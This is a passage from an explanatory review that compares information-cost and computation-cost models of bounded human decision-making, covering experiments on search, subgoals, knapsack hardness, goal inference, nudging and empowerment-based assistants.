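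Another experiment tested whether similar situations are harder to tell apart. Students had to decide whether the number of red balls was above a cut-off near 50, and the payment for a right answer was always the same. The Shannon model predicts equal accuracy at every number on the same side of the cut-off. But accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from an even split. Someone who samples balls to estimate how many are red would show this pattern, because 51 red balls are much harder to tell from 50 than 60 are.

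Dean and Neligh accounted for it with a different information cost. Hébert and Woodford (2017), in *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, derived this cost from a process of gathering evidence step by step. It puts neighbouring states into groups and adds a cost for telling apart states in the same group. To fit the experiments on stakes and similarity together, Dean and Neligh needed both this feature and a more flexible response to rewards. The published version of the study, Dean and Neligh (2023), again rejects costs that are linear in Shannon entropy and favours a more general information cost. The working paper did not fit a model with a cost for each step of looking or counting, so we don't know whether such a model could explain both results with fewer adjustable parameters.

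## Which model explains planning and search?

People who are planning can see all their options and still not know which is best. A computation-cost model predicts which possibilities they will examine, in what order, and when they will stop. An information-cost model usually predicts only what they will choose. The two models are hard to compare because people's choices reveal little about the search behind them. For example, one puzzle has only eight possible routes, but a person could examine what lies ahead in more than 2.7 billion different sequences.

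### Making the search visible

Psychologists designed that puzzle to watch people search. A spider moves across a web, and each spot on the web hides a reward of −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, all equally likely. The player chooses a route of three moves and earns the sum of the rewards along it. Before moving, the player can click on spots to reveal their rewards, beginning next to the spider and working outwards, with a three-second wait after each click. Each click stands for one node expansion. The method comes from older research on risky choice, in which people clicked on the cells of a table to see what different gambles would pay.

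In the first of four experiments, 95 people played 25 rounds each. The researchers compared the players' clicks with a meta-level decision process that chooses each click, and when to stop, to maximize the expected reward minus a fixed cost per click. The other models were random clicking, a myopic rule that looks one click ahead, and 48 heuristics. Each heuristic combined a standard search order with up to four shortcuts, such as stopping at the first good-enough route or abandoning routes that start badly. The researchers fitted each model to some of each player's rounds and tested it on the rest.

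People scored only 0.9 points a round below the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and 4.9 points above random clicking. The optimal model was the best predictor for 45 people, and some form of best-first search was the best predictor for another 41. Best-first search always extends the route that looks most promising so far. It is nearly optimal in this puzzle, so the two are hard to tell apart.

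The second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large rewards and losses could appear. When they could appear only on the first step of each path, people tended to check the first step of several paths. When they could appear only on the last step, people clicked through to the end of one path before trying another. The optimal model predicts both patterns, but no single search order explains both.

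In the third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere. When the largest rewards were at the end, they often started there and worked backwards. But when rewards were equally variable at every step, 92% of their clicks followed the order of travel, compared with 76% for the optimal model. People seem to prefer imagining events in the order in which they would happen. The same preference appeared when 93 people planned road trips by typing city names to see hotel prices. After the researchers added this preference to the models, the optimal model predicted behaviour better than the heuristics in seven of the eight versions of the task. The myopic rule generally predicted behaviour poorly, so researchers should be cautious about using it as a shortcut.

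None of these models had an information cost, so the experiments show that people search efficiently, but not that an information-cost model would fit worse. In the first experiment, the information cost and the computation cost are partly the same. Each hidden reward has four equally likely values, so each click reveals exactly 2 bits, and a fixed price per click is also a fixed price per bit. The costs differ because people in Matějka and McKay's model can ask any question, so finding out which of eight routes is best takes at most 3 bits. A player who can only click might have to reveal most of the 16 rewards, at 2 bits each, to be sure which route is best.

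The game itself imposes this restriction and the three-second delay. It also keeps every revealed reward on the screen, so players don't need to remember them. The researchers acknowledge that making planning visible may change how people plan, and that people may plan less well when they have to rely on memory. Because the task did not require forward search, they take the preference for it as a sign that people brought their usual habits to the task.

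### Inferring search from moves

Researchers can infer how people search from their moves in a game, without assigning a computation cost to each thought. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) did this with a version of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used the same game with patients, puts the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, too many for anyone to search them all.

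In one model of planning, a player repeatedly extends the most promising line of play and has some chance of stopping after each step. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that, for people with hours of practice, the estimated amount of search corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. According to *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), planning depth grew with expertise. The model describes human moves well enough that *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* took it as a starting point. That paper used neural networks trained on a very large set of games to estimate how much better any model could describe those moves.

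Nobody observed these searches directly, however, and an information-cost model with a learned default could explain some of the improvement. If one of 20 possible moves wins, always playing it takes 4.3 bits for a beginner with a uniform default, but only 1 bit for an expert whose learned default is to play it half the time. With the same penalty per bit, the expert will win more often and may appear to have looked further ahead.

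Better judgement of positions could have a similar effect. The expert model in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* looks further ahead than the paper's beginner model, but it also evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way. To isolate search, a researcher would need positions in which the familiar-looking move is wrong and only looking ahead reveals why. Conversely, a person who has learned to go for nearby rewards by default can look like someone who plans only a few steps ahead.

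### Choosing where to break a journey

People also make planning easier by setting subgoals. Suppose a destination is eight steps away, and each junction offers three ways forward. Someone who checks every eight-step route must examine 3⁸ = 6,561 routes. If they first plan a route to a suitable halfway point and then plan the rest, they examine only 2 × 3⁴ = 162.

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested whether people choose subgoals that reduce the amount of search. Their model scores a set of subgoals by adding the length of the resulting routes to the number of search steps, so lower scores are better. They analysed data from 806 people, each of whom learned one of 30 networks of eight places. The screen showed the places arranged randomly around a circle and, during each journey, only the links from the current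 place. People therefore couldn't find their way just by heading in roughly the right direction.

After 30 practice journeys, participants named a place they would visit on the way to a destination for ten journeys, and then a place they would set as a subgoal for ten journeys. They also chose one place they would like to be able to teleport to. The table shows how much each account improved on the assumption that people chose at random (higher is better within each column).

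| Account of subgoals | Place on the way | Subgoal | Teleportation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place on many shortest routes | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Search cost, deepening search | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Search cost, breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Shortest description of routes | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Inferred groups of places | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| Places visited most often | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
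| Search cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |

Deepening search looks one step ahead, then starts again and looks two steps ahead, and so on. Breadth-first search examines places in order of distance and keeps a record of the places it has visited. The model based on deepening search beat both earlier theories that derive subgoals from a general principle. Of these two, the theory by Solway and colleagues is closer to an information cost. Its subgoals are the ones that make the best routes as short as possible to write down, given that parts of one route can be reused in another.

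This is evidence that search costs matter, but it doesn't directly refute information costs, because no model in the comparison used the KL divergence or mutual information of a person's policy. Description length is a different quantity from either. Solway's theory also divides the network into regions, so Correa and colleagues had to decide which boundary locations counted as subgoals. They note that this choice matters in asymmetric networks.

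The table also shows that the accuracy of a search-cost model depends heavily on the search procedure the modeller chooses. All three search-cost models follow the same principle, but one predicts subgoals better than every earlier theory and another does worse than simply counting visits. The experiment could not show which procedure people used. The best predictor was a heuristic that picks places lying on many of the shortest routes. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like this heuristic to approximate the search-cost solution, though calculating the heuristic exactly would require finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places. *Learning to Decompose* reports that human-like subgoal preferences also emerge in neural networks that learn to navigate such networks of places, so perhaps people can acquire these preferences through practice without calculating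 search costs.

People's stated subgoals predicted their routes only modestly. When several routes were equally short, the route a person took passed through the subgoal they later named 75% of the time, compared with 71% expected by chance.

Subgoals can also reduce the information that decisions require. *A space of goals* gives the example of hikers in poor visibility who deliberately aim to one side of their destination, then follow a feature such as a stream to reach it. This takes less precise navigation than walking straight there. The hikers accept a longer walk in return for simpler decisions, as an information-cost model would predict.

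### Harder problems with the same payoff

A more decisive test would change how much computation a problem requires without changing what the answers are worth. This is possible with the knapsack problem, in which a person tries to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays under a limit. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* contrasts such problems with simple choices between items, which people make within hundreds of milliseconds even when the items have similar values.

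In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. People found the best selection of items in 37% of attempts, with success rates ranging from under 3% on one problem to 74% on another.

Murawski and Bossaerts measured difficulty using an algorithm. Its simplest version, called greedy, keeps adding the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth $66, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $50 each. The greedy version takes the $66 item and has no room for anything else. If it starts with one of the $50 items instead, it adds the other and reaches $100. This problem has a difficulty of 1 because the algorithm has to try starting sets of one item to succeed. Harder problems require starting sets of two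 or more. People succeeded less often as this number rose, and their first few choices tended to follow the greedy rule.

Computational difficulty may not be the only reason participants missed the best selection, because their pay depended on how close they came to the best value, and on average they reached 97.4% of it. A person following the Boltzmann model would often miss the best selection if many others were almost as good, but would still earn nearly as much. The results fit this explanation, since participants came closest to the best value on the problems where they were least likely to find the best selection.

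The study's results also fit poorly with a simple computation-cost model. People's average gain from further search soon fell to zero, yet they kept searching and took nearly three minutes on average to submit an answer. If each step had a cost, many of those steps were apparently not worth taking. But people couldn't tell whether they had already found the best selection, so continuing may have seemed more worthwhile than it was.

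Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, used a yes-or-no version that avoids the problem of near misses. Twenty people, each lying in a brain scanner, decided whether any selection within the weight limit would reach a target value. Almost any selection will reach a very low target, and none will reach a very high one. On average, computers need the most steps when the target is near the point where half of randomly generated problems have a solution. Half of the 56 problems were hard and half were easy, and the correct answer was yes for half of each group.

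People were right 78% of the time overall. The odds of a right answer were about a third as high on the hard problems as on the easy ones, so someone who got 85% of the easy problems right would get about 65% of the hard ones right. Whether the correct answer was yes or no made no clear difference.

If every right answer is worth the same, a difference in accuracy between easy and hard yes-or-no problems is the clearest kind of evidence against a pure information cost. The two options have the same values in both problems, and a right answer carries at most one bit. A person with a fixed cost per unit of information should therefore be equally accurate on both. A habit of saying yes or no can't explain the difference, because each answer is correct equally often. But the amount of work differs. Six items allow 64 selections, and a person checking them in random order will need about 32 tries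 on average if only one reaches the target, but about 7 if eight do.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, found similar effects in two other yes-or-no tasks. In one, people had to decide whether a route through 20 cities could be shorter than a given length, and in the other, whether some setting of a group of switches would turn on every light. In both tasks, people were less accurate on hard problems even though they spent longer on them. The extra time was about 5 seconds for routes (with a 40-second limit) and 16 seconds for switches (with a 110-second limit). People were faster and more accurate when a problem had more solutions.

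If people tried candidates at random, they should search for about equally long on all problems with no solution, since no candidate will ever work. But in the experiments, people searched for longer when the target was only just out of reach. Franco and colleagues conclude that people can rule out many candidates at once. For instance, if the three lightest items together exceed the weight limit, a person can skip every selection of three or more.

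An information cost that rises when situations are more alike could still explain some of these results. A target just out of reach is harder to tell from one just within reach, just as similar numbers of red balls are harder to tell apart in Dean and Neligh's experiment. Someone who forms only a rough impression of whether the target is too high will do better on easy problems without examining any combinations. Hardness effects are therefore evidence against the ordinary KL and mutual-information costs, but not against this one.

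Puzzles without a numerical target could reduce this ambiguity. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a game in which a player must collect every gem on a grid without passing through the same point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to plan as many as eight gems ahead. The goal and rules are the same in both cases.

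Computation-cost models also have to explain why some people do better than others. Franco and colleagues combined data from their 2024 study with data from an earlier experiment and found that success on knapsack problems was only weakly related to scores on tests of memory, strategy use and mental arithmetic. Lieder and Griffiths recommend independent measurements of this kind, but here the scores would have predicted little of the difference in people's success.

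### Planning only what matters now

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two costs favours an information cost, though an unusual one. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2020) begins with someone packing for a flight, who may plan to take a car to the airport but won't yet think about how to get from security to the gate. In the model, people decide how precisely to plan their action at each place they might later reach. The cost is the KL divergence of these planned actions from a uniform default, summed over all those places.

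In a maze with four possible moves from each square, settling on one move has a planning cost of 1.39 nats, and leaving the choice entirely open has none. A plan that settles the move at three doorways therefore takes about 4.2 nats, while one that settles every move on 20 squares takes about 28. The model picks the plan with the best trade-off between reward and planning cost, including the cost of any planning the person will do later.

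Ho and colleagues timed how long 50 people took to make their first move in each of 50 mazes, and used data from 48 of the people. They then tested how much each measure of planning improved predictions of these times when all the other measures were already included.

| Measure of planning | Improvement in fit |
| --- | --- |
| Information cost of the partial plan | 37.7 |
| Rounds of a standard planning calculation | 24.1 |
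| Places examined by A* search | 18.6 |
| Length of the shortest route | 14.1 |
| Information cost of the first step alone | 0.8 |

A* is a standard search method that examines places in order of how promising they look. By itself, the partial-plan cost explained 12% of the variation in average response times between mazes, while the number of places A* examined explained almost none. An information cost for the first step alone, which is closer to the models in earlier sections, did not reliably explain any variation beyond what the other measures explained.

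The comparison somewhat favored the partial-plan cost, because Ho and colleagues chose the mazes so that this cost would vary widely and did not do the same for the A* count. A* is also only one kind of search, and it always continues until it finds a complete shortest route. A search model that could stop early and leave distant details until later might have done much better. The second row of the table also counts computation steps, so the response times may reflect both kinds of cost.

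A second experiment tested whether people leave parts of their plans vague. Sixty people worked through 64 rounds in larger mazes, and in half of the rounds the game suddenly moved them to a random place. They responded more slowly when the model's plan for the new place differed more from its plan for the old one, and the A* measures did not reliably predict the delay. But the distance of the jump could explain much of this effect. When Ho and colleagues controlled for distance, the partial-plan measure improved the fit by 4.8 instead of 24.7, which was still statistically significant.

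The winning model shares features with both families. It measures cost in nats, as an information-cost model does, but it adds up that cost over imagined places, so the total rises with the number of future decisions a person works out, as a computation cost would. An assistant could use this model to predict which details someone has not yet thought about, which it could not do with a model that has an information cost only for the next action.

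More recent research on planning has tended to compare one computation-cost model with another. For example, *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) tests two accounts of which objects people include in their mental picture of a maze, and measures cost by the number of nodes expanded and objects included. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted both an information cost and a cost per step to the same planning choices. So far, the best evidence from a direct comparison concerns how long people hesitate in mazes rather than which way they go.

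## Which model predicts people better when a machine has to help them?

An assistant needs to predict what a person will do next, infer what they want, and predict how they will respond to help. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 19 days out of 20, although the tram is faster. An information-cost model with a strong default for the bus fits this record, and so does a computation-cost model in which the commuter has never compared the timetables. Both predict another bus ride tomorrow, but they predict different responses to help. Telling the commuter how much faster the tram is may change little under the first model, where the bus is a habit, but could change their choice at once under the second, where they have never made the comparison.

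*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recommends resource-rational models to engineers partly because they should carry over to new problems. A machine changes a person's task whenever it helps them, so it needs a model that carries over to the changed task.

### Predicting the next action

The maze with the blue and orange stars comes from a method that Jacob and colleagues call a latent inference budget model. It replaces the noise parameter of the Boltzmann model with an amount of computation, which the modeller infers from behaviour. Before each action, the person draws a budget b from their own distribution of budgets, searches until it runs out, and acts on the result. The probability of an action is therefore

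P(a) = Σ P(b) P(a | goal, b).

The modeller looks for the goals and budget distributions that make the observed actions most likely. Many search methods can stop at any moment with a usable answer, so the modeller doesn't have to run a separate search for each possible budget, which would be slow. A single search to a depth of 20 also supplies the predictions for every shorter depth, because it passes through them all.

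Suppose a walker is equally likely to want the orange star or the blue one, and equally likely to look one, two or three junctions ahead. Only looking three junctions ahead finds the orange star. A walker who wants blue will always head for blue, and one who wants orange will do so two times in three. If the walker heads for blue, the budget model therefore gives a 40% probability that they want orange. A Boltzmann model in which the preferred star is worth 1 more than the other and β is 3 gives 5%. If earlier mazes had shown that the walker rarely looks three junctions ahead, the budget model's figure would rise towards 50%.

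Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated walkers, who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. It predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed everyone looked 20 steps ahead. It also recovered each walker's budget almost exactly, while the Boltzmann model's noise estimates barely differed between walkers.

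But the walkers were programs that used the same search procedure as the budget model. The experiment shows that the method can recover people's limits if they think the way it assumes, but it doesn't test whether they do. Even with these walkers, the method failed to predict more than half of the moves. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated values of the exits, though the walkers also chose partly at random, so no model could have predicted every move.

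The advantage almost disappeared with real people. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The rival model adjusts the amount of noise for the maze and colour rows, and the influence of an anchor policy for the chess rows.

| What the model predicts | Separate estimates for each | Inferred budget | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated walker's next move | Walker | 44 | 20 |
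| Colour the speaker means | Skill level | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colour the speaker means | Difficulty level | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Colour the listener picks | Skill level | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| Colour the listener picks | Difficulty level | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Chess move | Player rating | 44.17 | 43.77 |
| Chess move | Opponent rating | 44.17 | 43.84 |
| Chess move | Time limit | 44.15 | 43.61 |

The colour results come from 948 games between pairs of people, with about 47,000 rounds. Both players see three colours, and the speaker describes one of them so that the listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. If the colour being described and another colour are both purple, a speaker who doesn't think about the listener may still say "purple", while one who does may say "blue" to avoid confusion.

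A model with no such reasoning already identified 83.3% of the speakers' colours, which left little room for improvement. The test set had about 4,700 rounds, so the budget model's lead by skill level is about five rounds and its deficit by difficulty is about 38. Its lead in predicting listeners by skill level is somewhat larger. This result is also the closest to predicting how people respond to help, because the listener is acting on someone else's hint.

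The inferred budgets may be more useful than the predictions. Judging by these budgets, the weakest pairs described colours literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener, and speakers did this only in the hardest rounds. The noise estimates showed no pattern as clear. An assistant could use the budgets to decide how literally to take someone's words. But Jacob and colleagues did not independently measure how much anyone reasoned, so the pattern in the budgets is plausible but unconfirmed.

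The chess comparison is the closest test of a computation budget against a divergence cost. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network to predict people's moves from about 6 million examples. Its predictions serve as the default, called the anchor policy. A tree search then examines possible continuations, giving priority to moves that the anchor policy rates as more likely. Fitting the budget model means estimating how many positions each group of players examines, while fitting the divergence-cost model means estimating the penalty for departing from the anchor policy. If that penalty is infinite, players follow the anchor policy exactly, and if it is zero, they rely entirely on the search.

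Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, explain how this pull relates to a divergence. They show that the share of the search devoted to each move approximates the policy P that maximizes

Σ P(a)V(a) − λ D(Q‖P),

where V(a) is the estimated value of a move and Q is the anchor policy. This reverses the usual information cost, which is D(P‖Q), and so changes the solution. In the earlier example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, a reversed penalty with λ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.25 and 0.27. The usual penalty with β = 1 gives 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28.

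The weight on the penalty is

λ = c√N/(K + N),

where c is the anchor's pull, N is the number of simulated lines of play and K is the number of legal moves. Halving c halves λ. With 30 legal moves, increasing the search from 1,000 lines to 4,000 has about the same effect. The two chess models therefore adjust the same penalty by different means, and we should expect them to make similar predictions. The main difference is that a longer search also improves the estimates of what each move is worth.

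The budget model led in all three comparisons, by 0.33 to 0.54 percentage points, or about 40 to 65 of the 12,040 test moves. The comparisons used the same moves, so they are not independent confirmations. Including some search improved predictions more than inferring how much search to include. The anchor alone predicted 42.06% of moves, and a fixed search of 100 positions raised this to 43.64%. Both models described the players similarly. As ratings and time limits rose, the inferred search grew longer and the inferred pull of the anchor weakened.

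These results favour a model that includes some computation. They don't show how a pure information-cost model would perform, because the rival model also uses search. The anchor came from the moves of a large population, and one fitted to each player's own habits might predict better.

### Inferring the goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer goals from partial and failed plans using a model in which the length of each search is random. With the settings they used most, a search covers about 38 future positions on average, and very short or very long searches are unlikely.

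They compared this model with a Boltzmann model on ten paths through their gem puzzle, six of which involved mistakes or failure. Eight people watched the same paths and judged at regular intervals which of three gems the player wanted. The budget model's estimates correlated with the people's average judgments at 0.89, and the Boltzmann model's at 0.51. On one path, the player picks up a key and then turns back for a second one, which only the blue gem requires. The observers and the budget model then settled on the blue gem. The Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because it treats turning back as a fairly likely random error.

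This comparison measures agreement with human observers, who could be wrong about the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also checked the estimates against the true goals of simulated players, and the result was less clear. After three quarters of the path, the budget model ranked the true goal first in 74% of gem puzzles, compared with 80% for the Boltzmann model. In a game where players stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words, the figures were 91% and 96%. In that game, however, the budget model gave the true word a probability of 90%, compared with 45% for the Boltzmann model.

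The Boltzmann model had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it the complete paths before it calculated what each action was worth. Without this help, it did no better than chance in the gem puzzle, largely because its calculations had not converged. This failure to converge is a serious drawback for an assistant that has to respond quickly, but it is weak evidence about how people make mistakes. The budget model needs less computation because it extends a possible plan only when the player goes beyond it.

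The method also worked with real players. Five people provided 30 paths each, and the budget model ranked their true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle (33% by chance) and 73% of the time in the word game (20% by chance). The main results include no Boltzmann score for these paths, so they don't show which model better infers real people's goals. An information-cost model whose default reflected common mistakes might also explain why players waste the first key, but nobody appears to have fitted one to these puzzles.

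### When the assumed limit is wrong

No model of a person will be exactly right, so an assistant's designer needs to know how quickly the inferred goal gets worse as the model does. The reassuring result of Hong and colleagues takes the form

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) D(P‖M),

where P is the person's real policy and M is the assistant's model of it, with the divergence averaged over the situations the person reaches. The constant c is larger when a small change in the reward would make the person's behaviour clearly less likely.

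The direction of the divergence matters for the choice of model, because if the person ever does something to which the model gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Suppose a walker takes a certain turn 5% of the time. The divergence is 0.04 nats for a model that gives the turn a probability of 1%, 0.26 nats for one that gives it 0.01%, and infinite for one that gives it zero. A strict computation budget can easily produce such zeros, for instance by ruling out a star that the walker happens to notice from far away, while a KL penalty cannot if its default gives every action some probability. Jacob et al. and Zhi-Xuan et al. reduce this risk by adding randomness to their models.

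The guarantee also requires people to respond sensibly to rewards. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should never switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. A strict planning horizon violates the guarantee's assumptions in another way. If a reward lies beyond the walker's horizon, its size has no effect on the path, so watching the walker can't reveal it. Hong and colleagues tested a milder kind of short-sightedness, in which people give later rewards less weight but don't ignore them.

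Hong and colleagues also tested their result with ten people who tried to land a spacecraft in a video game. The assistant had to infer where the landing pad was. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an assistant that modeled them as experts would tend to place the pad too close to where they crashed. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and gave the assistant models that mixed this program with an expert pilot in different proportions. The assistant's estimates of the pad's location improved steadily as the imitation's share rose.

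In this experiment, each change moved the model directly towards the right answer. A designer who has chosen the wrong kind of limit may not be able to improve the model this way. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, assuming Boltzmann errors for everyone affected the inferred rewards far more than which bias a person had.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper package on its merits and picks one with flashy packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two packages will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Some mistakes about a person's options do less damage than others, so a designer who is unsure of a person's limits may be able to err in the safer direction.

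### Predicting the response to help

Help changes the decision a person faces, so an assistant has to predict behaviour in a situation its earlier observations may not cover. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) treat some kinds of help as changes in the cost of particular thoughts. They model the person's thinking as a meta-level decision process, list the changes a helper could make to it, and calculate which change would maximize the quality of the decision minus the cost of thinking.

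In the experiment, 150 people played a game with six options. The colour of a randomly drawn ball determined which of an option's three payoffs the player received. Many of the payoffs were hidden. Revealing one took up to four clicks, and each click cost one point. In every round, the researchers removed six of the roughly 36 clicks needed to reveal everything. People earned 89.66 points a round when the model chose which clicks to remove, compared with 81.55 when the choice was random. They also spent fewer points on clicks when the model chose.

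Some of this gain probably did not come from predicting people. The program that chose the reductions had access to the hidden payoffs, while the random reductions made no use of them. A helper that simply revealed the largest payoffs might also have done well.

*Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2023) included a stricter comparison, which Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) describe in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*. People chose between five baskets containing different numbers of five prizes, and could pay to see the numbers. Six numbers were visible from the start. Three were always chosen at random, and the other three were either also random, the most extreme in the table, or the ones the model predicted would help most. The model's selection improved people's decisions more than the other two methods did. Picking the extreme numbers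 also requires knowledge of the hidden table, so the model's advantage over that method is better evidence that predicting how people will think helps.

The same kind of model accounts for the effects of default options, suggestions and cheaper access to some of the information. In the experiment on defaults, people could accept the basket with the most prizes, which is the best choice for someone who values all the prizes equally. They earned about 175 points with this offer and 161 without it, compared with 150 for choosing at random and 184 for optimal play.

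An information-cost model can represent such an offer by raising the basket's default probability. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for one of five equally likely baskets, the odds of choosing it over any other basket quadruple. But the model doesn't determine the size of the increase, so the modeller has to estimate it from data. A computation-cost model derives the effect from the computation needed to examine the alternatives, so it can predict the effect before anyone has tried the offer. The nudging experiments don't appear to have included an information-cost model for comparison, so they don't show how much this advantage matters in practice.

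Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that clicking reveals thoughts an assistant would normally have to infer. A person may also take a nudge as a sign of what the helper wants, which the model does not account for. The calculation in the 2020 experiment used the myopic rule, which describes people well in that kind of game but not in the spider puzzle.

*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* uses an information-cost model to predict whether a user will accept a proposed change to a piece of work. The default is to reject, and it becomes stronger as the proposal moves further from the current version. The probability of acceptance is

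1/(1 + exp(−κ(G − ρd²))),

where G is the gain in value, d is the distance of the proposal from the current version, ρ is the user's difficulty in checking changes, and κ measures how decisively they respond. Suppose κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, and the gain equals the distance. The user accepts a change of size 1 62% of the time, a change of size 2 half the time, and a change of size 3 only 18% of the time. The response to a change of about size 3 tells the assistant most about ρ, because users accept very small changes however hard they find checking, and reject very large ones almost regardless. An assistant that always makes the proposal most likely to succeed will therefore learn slowly.

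In simulations where distant changes were hard to check, an assistant that planned for what it would learn reached the user's goal in 52% of cases, compared with 22% for one that used the same model but considered only its next proposal. When checking was easier, planning ahead did not help. All the users were simulated and followed the formula the assistant assumed.

This model has the form of an information cost, but its penalty represents the work of checking. A researcher could distinguish the two by adding a clear summary to a long proposal. The summary doesn't change the proposal's distance from the current version, so the formula predicts no change in acceptance unless the modeller also lowers ρ. A model with a cost for each step of checking predicts that more people will accept.

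In *More Than Irrational*, forgetful users act sensibly on false beliefs. An assistant that can tell what a user has forgotten could offer a reminder, but it would have no reason to if it modeled the user's mistakes as random. The paper's method assumes the assistant already knows how the environment works.

Combining the two costs may work better than choosing between them. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants with eight models of a human builder and tested each assistant with all eight. The best assistants were trained with piKL models, which search for good actions while a KL penalty keeps them close to a policy learned from people. These assistants helped the simulated builders complete more of the structure with fewer actions. Training with models of rational or Boltzmann-rational builders worked worst. This comparison shows which assistants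 work best across a range of assumptions about people, but all the builders were simulated, and real builders could differ from all eight models.

Language models would be a poor substitute for people in such tests. Cherep and colleagues gave the nudging games to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now several generations old, and found them much more susceptible to nudges than people. A designer who tested an assistant on such models could greatly overestimate how readily people would accept its suggestions.

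No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted both a default policy and a computation budget to the same people and compared how well each predicts what they do when a machine helps them. Such a study would need to fit the default to each person's own earlier choices, because a default taken from other people could predict worse for reasons unrelated to the type of cost. It would also need to include help that people had not received before, because a default fitted to unaided choices might predict the next unaided choice very well and still fail as soon as the assistant makes a suggestion.

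## Do the two models give different estimates of a person's empowerment?

Empowerment was originally defined as channel capacity, which does not depend on how a person thinks. Two other measures, effective empowerment and the newer goal-attainment power, do depend on it. Replacing an information cost with a computation cost in these measures can change the estimate from about 9 bits to a third of a bit, and can change which kind of help an assistant would offer.

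### Measures without a model of the person

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built assistants that try to increase a person's channel capacity and have no model of the person's goal or policy. In one simulation, heavy blocks trap a person on a grid, and the assistant can move the blocks. To estimate the person's channel capacity, the assistant samples 1,000 random sequences of the person's moves and takes the logarithm of the number of different end states. It assumes nothing about the person except that they can step onto any free neighbouring square.

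The assistant that tried to increase empowerment enabled a person surrounded by four blocks in the centre of the grid to reach their goal in every trial. An assistant that tried to infer the goal, and treated every square as a candidate, succeeded in only half the trials because it sometimes put a block on the goal. With just two candidates, one of them correct, goal inference succeeded in every trial, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment assistant.

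Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people who tried to land a spacecraft in a video game, with a program as their copilot. The program simulated ten random sequences of actions from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied, since the craft can be anywhere on the screen and counting end states would not work. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded this variation, and 17% when it did not.

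The copilot helped mainly by steadying the craft. Almost anyone finds a steady craft easier to fly, so the copilot could help without a model of the player's limits. But when Du and colleagues gave the variation too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Variation can also increase without giving the player more control, for example if gusts of wind scatter the craft at random. The researchers acknowledge that their measure assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

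### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase effective empowerment, which they define as the mutual information between a person's current action and a later state. The assistant learns to predict later states with and without the person's action as an input, and the difference between the predictions shows how much the action affects the later state. The person's limits affect the estimate through the actions they take, and the method doesn't require a theory of what causes those limits.

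Myers and colleagues picture this mutual information as the distance, measured by KL divergence, between the average future and the most distant future that an action can bring about. Mutual information is actually the average distance over the actions the person takes, which equals the greatest distance only for the action probabilities that define channel capacity. For the person in the earlier example who presses one of 100 buttons at random, the greatest distance is 6.6 bits and the average is 0.08 bits.

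The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and reward. For a sufficiently long horizon,

average reward ≥ (e/β) √(effective empowerment),

with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and empowerment in nats. The proof assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann model with inverse temperature β, that their possible goals cover all states evenly, and that they can eventually reach every state. One nat of effective empowerment guarantees an average reward of at least 0.91 if β is 3, but only 0.27 if β is 10. A key step in the proof uses the Boltzmann formula, so the guarantee does not cover a person who stops after a fixed number of steps of thought.

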